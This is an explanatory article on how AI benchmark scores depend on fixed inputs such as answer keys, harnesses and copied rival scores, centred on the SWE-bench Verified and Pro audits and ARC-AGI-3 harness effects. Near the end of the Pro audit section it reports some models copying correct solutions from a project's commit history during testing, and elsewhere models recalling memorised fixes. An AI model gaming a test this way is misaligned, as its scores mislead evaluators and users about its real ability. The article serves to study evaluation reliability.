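# What Counts as a Fixed Input in AI Evaluation When Developers Share Benchmarks

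## What does an AI evaluation take as given?

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it tends to behave. Most published results come from *benchmarks*, which are sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and publish the scores when they release it, and researchers use the scores to follow progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the start of the deep learning boom to 2012, when a neural network beat other methods at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark. Benchmarks will also help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre.

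Every evaluation depends on *fixed inputs*, which are things it takes as given and does not measure again. These include the questions, the decisions about which answers are right, and often a competing model's score, taken directly from the competitor's own report. The phrase is a plain description, not a technical term. The nearest established usage is in *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which distinguishes a model's accuracy on "this specific, fixed benchmark" from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. "Fixed" there applies to the questions, but many other parts of an evaluation are also fixed.

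### From question to published score

Suppose a company, Alder, wants to know how well its new model, Alder-3, handles laboratory chemistry. (The companies, models and benchmark are invented.) Alder picks LabChem, a benchmark of 250 short-answer questions, called *items*, that a university group published two years ago. Alder gives the model each item four times, reports a score of 81%, and includes a table showing scores of 70% for professional chemists and 78% for a rival company's model, Birch-2.

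Alder takes LabChem's 250 questions as given and measures what its model writes in reply. It assumes that the questions are a fair sample of laboratory chemistry, that each has one clear answer, and that the model has not been exposed to them before. The last assumption fails if there is *contamination*, which means that information about the answers reaches a model through training or during the test, so that its score overstates the ability claimed. LabChem has been on the public web for two years, and Alder cannot rule out contamination from the score alone. The university group did not keep a *held-out set*, a set of questions withheld from publication and from developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

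The next input is the *answer key*, the reference answers (or, for programming tasks, the tests) used to mark a model's output. Suppose item 112 asks for the pH of a solution and the key lists 4.2, when the correct value is 4.7. A model that answers correctly loses the point, while one that repeats the question-writer's mistake gains it. Alder's run would not reveal the mistake, because it only compares replies with the key. Finding it takes an *item audit*, a review of a benchmark's questions, answer keys and tests for faults, which here means paying chemists to work the problems again. If ten developers' models all answer 4.7, all ten lose the point. This is a *common error*, one that affects every developer's score in the same direction, so averaging the scores does not remove it.

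The model receives LabChem's questions through a *harness*, the software that gives a model the items and tools, collects its output and scores it. Alder's harness wraps each question in a prompt, allows a calculator, and cuts off replies beyond a certain length. A model that hits the cut-off before stating its answer gets nothing for that item, however well it was doing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) opens its treatment of evaluation with this failure. Alder therefore measures performance inside one harness and assumes that the harness does not hinder the model. The harness is part of the *setup*, which is all the choices behind a run, including the tools, the prompt, the reasoning effort (how much computation the model spends before it answers), the number of trials and the items included. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports, for example, that infrastructure trouble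 led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

Chemists phrase the same answer in many ways, so Alder has a second language model compare each reply with the key. Alder measures how often this grader marks a reply correct, and assumes that a chemist would have marked each reply the same way. This assumption is fairly easy to test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to validate such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The grader is still a fixed input for all the replies outside the sample.

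An evaluation also takes as given which model was tested. "Alder-3" is a name for a particular set of trained parameters running on particular machines with particular settings. Alder presumably knows which parameters it tested, but an outsider who uses "Alder-3" through a cloud provider six months later knows much less. Epoch AI found that one provider, Amazon Bedrock, was not receiving the correct reasoning-effort setting from the intermediary service OpenRouter, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS model performed the same at all three effort levels. Anyone who published those three scores would have been reporting one configuration three times under different labels. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and every relevant setting.

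Neither of the two comparison figures in Alder's table is Alder's own measurement. The chemists' 70% comes from the original LabChem paper, which tested twelve volunteers. By reprinting it, Alder assumes that the twelve were competent, tried hard, and worked under conditions comparable to the model's, for example in whether they could use a calculator.

Birch-2's 78% comes from Birch's own release report, so it is a *self-reported score*, one published by the developer of the tested model. Alder could have done an *independent re-run*, a new run of the same benchmark on the same model by an organisation other than its developer, though Alder has its own interest in the result. Copying scores is more common. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twenty-two of the reports took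 some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and eight re-ran the competing models under one setup. The counts are approximate because language models classified the reports and no human has checked their work, but the gap between 22 and eight is wide. Developers can copy scores carefully. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an outside score only if it came from the same benchmark version as its own, left out scores with no stated version, and warned readers that the resulting table did not compare the models under a common setup.

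Alder therefore contributed a thousand replies to its table, 810 of which a grader marked correct. It took the rest of the table from elsewhere.

### Whose score is it?

The 81% that the press release will report is Alder-3's score on version 1.0 of LabChem in Alder's setup. Suppose the university group corrects five wrong answers in the key and issues version 1.1. If Alder-3 had answered those five items correctly in all four trials, twenty more replies now count as correct and the score rises to 83%, even though the model and its output have not changed.

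Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the general point in the notation of psychological testing. Classical test theory writes an observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages out to zero. They argue that this is too simple for AI systems and that the score on item *i* looks more like this:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is a shift due to how the question is phrased, r(h) is a shift due to settings such as sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are), and g(c) is a shift due to context, such as the instructions that precede the question. Further runs in the same setup average out ε but leave the other shifts unchanged. Alder's three-point lead over Birch could come from a difference in θ, a difference in settings or context, or some of each, and a reader can't tell which from the two published numbers.

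The formula also oversimplifies by adding the same shift to every model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the score as B(M, H), which depends jointly on model M and harness H, and allow the two to interact. For example, a harness that forces a model to check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They object that the published score is nonetheless credited to the model alone. Their argument covers long tasks with many steps of tool use, among models of similar strength. The setup can matter much less on short question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, match independent runs even though nearly every evaluator words the prompt differently.

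A usable result therefore needs detailed documentation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends reporting the generation limit, the rule for extracting answers, the prompt and scoring method, the sampling settings, the exact model checkpoint and subset of tasks, and the uncertainty. Few conventions yet require this. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

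### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a score reliable may mean that repeating the evaluation would give the same number, that the marking is correct, or that the score measures the claimed ability. A score can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Repeatability is the easiest to check, by running the test again. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. The test has so few questions that these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range. NAAIMES notes that setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation, because the way the provider batches requests also affects replies. An average can also hide how consistently a model answers individual questions. NIST reports that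 a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, but gave far more consistent answers when a table question was repeated than when a logic question was.

What counts as a repeat also matters. Alder could put the same 250 questions to the model again, or it could use 250 new ones of the same kind. With new questions, the score also depends on which ones are drawn. For a score of 81% on 250 items, the usual formula gives a margin of up to about five points either way, which is wider than Alder's three-point lead over Birch.

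Repeating an evaluation does not make its marking correct. If ten of LabChem's 250 reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score 96% every time.

Whether a score shows the ability claimed is a question of *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Any of the links between these parts can be weak. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict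 how a model handles larger numbers. This weakness may remain even if the answer key is correct and repeated runs give the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can return a stable score while systematically covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. Alder-3's 81% on short written questions is decent evidence of how well it answers such questions, but weak evidence that it could plan a synthesis.

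Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark was valid, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

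These figures count what authors wrote down, so they don't show whether an argument for validity is correct or whether a benchmark is sound when its authors didn't defend it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It relied on one main reviewer for most papers, and where two people coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even with these limits, 16% is low for a field that ranks models by differences of a point or two.

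### Why not measure everything again?

The obvious reason to reuse earlier results is the cost of reproducing them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests AI agents under shared harnesses, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times, enough to give some indication of repeatability, would cost about $320,000. One pass through PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate research papers, costs roughly $9,500. Human baselines are expensive too. The one for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, took 71 attempts by experts. Few organisations could publish a report if they had to redo all of this for every model in its tables.

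Cost is a better excuse for copying a rival's score on some benchmarks than on others. Researchers have cut MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%, whereas Hugging Face estimates that the cost of agent benchmarks can be cut by a factor of 3.5 at most. Copying a rival's PaperBench score spares a developer a real expense, but a developer who copies a score on 250 chemistry questions is mostly avoiding some work.

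The other reason is that a comparison needs something that stays the same, which would be true even if testing were free. If the university group replaced LabChem's questions every year, a rise from 60% to 81% might mean better models or easier questions. The word "benchmark" comes from the same need in surveying. Eriksson and colleagues recount that surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a levelling rod, and measured elevations from that mark.

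An evaluator can hold an input constant without believing it is correct. If the recorded height of a surveyor's mark is a metre too high, every hill measured from it comes out a metre too high, but the difference in height between two hills is still right. Similarly, Alder may know that ten of LabChem's answers are wrong and still mark against version 1.0 because Birch used that version. The comparison is then fairer than it would be if Alder quietly corrected its own copy, but Alder cannot read the 81% as the share of the chemistry that its model got right.

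An error in a benchmark's answer key lowers some models' scores more than others. It takes a point from a strong model that answered the item correctly, but nothing from a weak model that would have missed it anyway. Errors that barely affect a comparison between mediocre models can therefore hide the difference between very good ones. Contamination is worse because it can raise one developer's score without changing another's.

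Holding everything constant isn't always right either. NAAIMES calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but treats prompts and settings as depending on the aim, since a model's performance with a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. Zhang and colleagues accept using a single harness to rank all models, provided the ranking is taken to hold only under that harness. Keeping an input constant requires at least a version label and agreement to use that version, but treating the input as correct requires evidence about the input itself. For LabChem's answer key, that would mean having chemists recheck the 250 questions.

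## How did SWE-bench Verified become a shared standard, and why was it dropped?

In 2024 OpenAI had software developers recheck 1,699 tasks from a programming benchmark called SWE-bench, much as the chemists would do for LabChem. It published 500 of the tasks that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI developers reported their Verified scores in model releases for about eighteen months. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew that recommendation. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI both organised the original check and published the evidence against the benchmark.

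### How a task is built and marked

Software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, keep a public record of their repairs. A user files an *issue*, such as a bug report. A contributor answers with a *pull request*, a proposed change that often includes new tests, and maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

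For each task, a model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It does not see the tests or the original fix, known as the *gold patch*. The model writes edits, and the harness applies them and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is resolved. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after the original fix, so they check whether the edits broke anything else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

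SWE-bench grades a model's solution with tests that a contributor wrote to check one particular change. The contributor had no reason to allow for a different solution to the same issue. Jimenez and colleagues counted it as a strength that models could solve a task in ways the original programmer had not, but that holds only where the tests accept any correct solution. The problem made little difference in 2023, when the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

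### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI became interested in SWE-bench because of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models. One of the framework's risk categories was model autonomy, and completing software engineering tasks unaided was a key part of its "Medium" level. A benchmark with impossible tasks would make a model look less autonomous than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` setting. But the test passes only if the new code gives a deprecation warning in the exact words that contributors agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

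OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, tested them on sample tasks, and gave them 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original 2,294. Three developers labelled each task separately, using a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how underspecified the issue description was and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. Including tasks with other serious problems, OpenAI removed 68.3%, leaving about 540. It kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

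OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, each time with the best harness available. Part of that rise could have come from a larger share of easy tasks, so OpenAI also compared scores within bands of similar difficulty. Those scores rose too, as they should when impossible tasks are removed. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 remaining tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

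OpenAI released the reviewers' labels for every task, along with the scoring guide they used. It warned that the reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, and that the internet text used to train large models probably already included the tasks.

### A number in every release

OpenAI presented the 500 tasks as ones its reviewers had verified to be non-problematic, and others repeated the description. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* page, part of the academic leaderboard discussed in the previous section, says that software engineers validated every task as "non-problematic". This description implies that the tasks have no problems, but a screening can miss some.

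By February 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list" when they release models. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a new set of runs by the benchmark's makers because model developers had not reported those scores themselves. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) says that Verified scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales presentations and plans for adopting AI tools. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

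Some of this trust was justified. In a review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) called the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents. Their main criticism was that it covered only simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. At that point, people mainly doubted how far Verified's scores generalised, and few questioned whether its tests marked answers correctly.

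### The February 2026 audit

The best published score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months before OpenAI's audit. The remaining failures could reflect limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers raised. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI judged these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

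In 49 of the 82, the fault was a *narrow test*, which requires a particular implementation and rejects other correct ones. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is that Pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints, which record what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't include that name. A model that fixes the diagrams using a function with a different name still fails, because the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

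Another 26 tasks had *wide tests*, which check for behaviour that the description did not specify. In one task from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, a contributor had used a single pull request to fix three separate issues in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only the third issue, in which the function misses the root zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

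The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. A strong model will often fail a task with a broken test, so this selection favored faulty tasks. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, or 16.4%. The rate could be higher, because a task that o3 solved every time might have tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix, and an audit of failures could not reveal that.

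Even a 16.4% share of faulty tasks was a serious problem for the scores of early 2026. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. A model scoring 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so if it fails all 82 faulty ones, only about 13 of its failures could show a lack of programming ability. The same faults mattered much less in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 33.2%. It failed 334 tasks, and the faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of those.

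Many faults survived a review designed to remove them, perhaps partly because a narrow test looks reasonable beside the fix it was written for. To see that the test is too narrow, a reviewer who has seen `get_annotation` in both the fix and the test has to imagine a correct solution without it. By 2026, OpenAI had many capable attempts at each task, and some failed in ways that strongly suggested the test was at fault.

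### What the models remembered

The 83.6% limit applies only to a model that fails every faulty task, but real models solved some of them. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning before its answer included the possibility that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model apparently used information about the later release to fill in what the issue had left out.

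OpenAI then looked for similar signs in its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every Verified task, it gave another model, GPT-5, the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the target model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much of this information the target produced that GPT-5 had not supplied. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

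All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix in Django's login code, including the exact condition it added, after seeing a short piece of the task description. Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the new pattern for checking usernames in another Django task after seeing only the task's identifier.

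This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material in training, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published one such exchange for each company and didn't report how many tasks each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix when pressed might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. It also concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, but the published examples don't establish how large that effect was.

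Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the broader argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid. Press (2026) argues that models do not memorise the answers, because scores started near 0%. The early results partly support him. The fixes were already public when Claude 2 scored 1.96%, and Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after 2023. Public code alone was therefore not enough to produce a high score in 2023. These results do not settle whether that was still true by 2026, when much stronger models had been trained and the benchmark had been online for over two years. In OpenAI's exchanges, later models recalled fixes in detail.

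Faulty tests and contamination also make each other worse. A model has to guess the name `get_annotation` unless it remembers the Pylint code, so memorization helps more on a faulty task than on a sound one.

### The recommended replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark released in September 2025 by Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. The move to Pro was already under way. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* tracker lists Pro scores for models that Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and ByteDance released before OpenAI's announcement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives two reasons: developers were changing over, and Pro offered a clearer signal of advanced ability.

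*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that should have resolved most of the earlier complaints. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 public, 858 held out, and 276 from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files, much larger than SWE-bench's. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code. People added written requirements to each task and named any functions the tests expected, which should have prevented the Pylint problem. They also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

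OpenAI ran its contamination probe on Pro before recommending it. The probe found some contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder than on Verified, and no model could produce a complete gold patch word for word. The February announcement does not report an audit of Pro's individual items like the one that had just discredited Verified.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two scores come from different setups. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the 23.3% was Scale AI's own early result for OpenAI's GPT-5. The page's leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Anthropic self-reported the 80.3% in June 2026. So perhaps a third of the 57-point rise came from running GPT-5 differently, though the rest is still very large.

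### The second audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published its item audit of Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. That review marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before consulting the automated analysis. They marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

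These percentages are shares of the whole public set, so they can't be compared directly with the 59.4% from February. Verified's 16.4% is a closer comparison, but still a rough one because the two audits used different methods to find faults.

The audit again found narrow and wide tests, under new names. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions ask for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents put it at 4.1%. Faults of this kind raise scores, and the February audit had mostly been unable to detect them.

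The top score of 80.3% now looked odd. It means a model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unmarked, so at least 105 of the passes must be on tasks they called broken. If the agents' count of 200 broken tasks is right instead, the minimum is 56. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but probably not all. The engineers put 9.4% of the tasks, about 69, in this group. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers thought were broken mainly in some other way.

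Possible explanations are that the model remembered the fixes, that it guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or that some tasks were less broken than the engineers believed. In June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had also found that some models copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the log of past changes to its code. The firm replaced Pro in its coding index with another benchmark, DeepSWE, about three weeks before OpenAI published its audit.

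OpenAI retracted its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It blamed the use of pull requests as the source of the tasks, because the tests in a pull request check one specific change and the people involved often work out the details in long discussions. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

The audit's timing drew suspicion. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that it came out in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Critics in Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accused OpenAI of rewriting the exam because it was losing, as xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken it. OpenAI did gain when Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus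 4.8. Scale AI also had ties to Meta, an OpenAI competitor, which had bought 49% of the company a year before the audit while OpenAI was winding down its own work with Scale AI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

None of this affects whether a test expects one space or two. It would matter less if outsiders could check all of OpenAI's verdicts, but Ganhotra points out that neither of the 2026 audits came with labels for individual tasks. Outsiders can inspect the examples OpenAI named, but they can't rescore models on the tasks that passed, as they could with the labels OpenAI released in 2024.

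### Who kept reporting the scores

OpenAI kept to its February decision on Verified. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' own publications has no Verified score for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. OpenAI did report a Pro score of 58.6% for that model. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI added a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

Anthropic continued to report scores on both Verified and Pro. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers both benchmarks and two related ones, and gives Mythos 5 scores of 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. Anthropic had also acknowledged the contamination problem. Ganhotra quotes a footnote to its earlier Opus 4.7 release, which reports that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" on these benchmarks. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* tracker records that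 Anthropic published a Pro score of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, after OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the benchmark.

Mythos 5's 95.5% on Verified means it passed at least 59 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. On Pro, if Anthropic ran the same 731 tasks, 93.0% means passing at least 197 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Anthropic's models are very strong programmers and may have worked out many of the unstated requirements, but we can't tell from scores this high whether they did that or had memorized the solutions. The table in R&D World puts Mythos 5 ahead of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, by 1.6 points on Verified, which is eight tasks on a benchmark with at least 82 faulty ones.

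Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark, though it has a scored version that uses 484 of the tasks. But in June 2026, four months after OpenAI had dropped the benchmark, its makers still offered it on the SWE-bench website for "reliable evaluation" of coding agents and language models.

Scale AI had corrected *SWE-Bench Pro* at least once before either audit appeared. According to a February 2026 entry on its code page for the benchmark, it removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025, and others that it had never meant to include. As of October 2026, its leaderboard page did not mention OpenAI's audit. The page still described how human experts had verified the tests, and it ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first at 61.5%. Scale AI also holds the 858 unpublished tasks, which it set aside to check whether models were overfitting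 to the public ones. Results on those tasks could help show how much of the rise to 80% was real, but Scale AI's stated policy is to keep those results off its public leaderboards.

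## Can scores reported by different developers be compared?

Different developers' scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare, even if every question is sound, because each developer chooses its own setup. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has this problem in addition to its faulty tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published scores on it but ran it in different ways, and Anthropic changed its setup in most of its releases.

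### What changed from one release to the next

Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept that setup through Opus 4.5, whose score it averaged over five trials. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it went back to five trials and set reasoning effort to the maximum.

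OpenAI was more consistent, running 477 of the 500 tasks from o3-mini onwards. It averaged o3-mini's score over four trials. Google published few details for Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3 it averaged 10 trials, apparently on all 500 tasks, and gave the model a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting its answer.

Turning reasoning on matters much more than running more trials, because it changes what the model can do. A rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would therefore combine any improvement in the model with the effect of letting it reason. Averaging over 25 trials instead of five cuts the random variation between runs by a bit more than half, but doesn't push the score up or down.

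Tools and harnesses can matter just as much. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. The interface that carries requests to the model can also change the result. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the generic one that most providers support.

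Combining several answers to each question can also raise a score. OpenAI used *majority voting* for some of its results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model answers each question many times, and only its most common answer counts. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered. The question adds 0.6 of a point to the model's total if single attempts are averaged, but almost a full point with 64 votes. OpenAI used 64 votes for o1 and eight for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and added tools, and it warned readers not to compare scores with tools directly to scores without them.

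### What does 80% on 477 tasks mean?

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 80% on the 477-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which means it solved about 382 tasks. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and nobody knows how the model would have done on the other 23. Its full score would be about 76% if it failed them all and about 81% if it solved them all, so a rival model that scored 79% on all 500 tasks could be ahead or behind.

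The true figure is probably close to 80%, towards the top of that range. OpenAI left tasks out because of infrastructure problems, not because its models had failed them, so the missing tasks may well resemble the rest. But tasks that are awkward to run may also be unusually hard or easy, and the published percentage doesn't show whether they are. The range is 4.6 points wide, while the best published score on Verified rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's first audit.

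This problem is easy to fix. A developer that ran all 500 tasks already has its results on OpenAI's 477, so if it published which tasks its model solved, anyone could calculate both scores on the same subset without running a model again. Differences in reasoning, tools or prompts are harder to correct for because they change the model's answers.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation makes the benchmark and tests the models itself, so its results can show how the harness affects scores when the tester stays the same.

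Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists the 100% score, dated 17 November 2026, in a column that does not name the harness.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under ARC Prize's published testing policy, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that it still fits within the model's input limit.

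Changing the harness also changes which model comes first:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores come from Faisal. Fable's 97.7% comes from the ARC Prize results page and is presumably an adapter result, since it is far above the model's standard score. OpenAI's model leads by about two points with the adapters but trails by 11 with the standard harness. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the three models.

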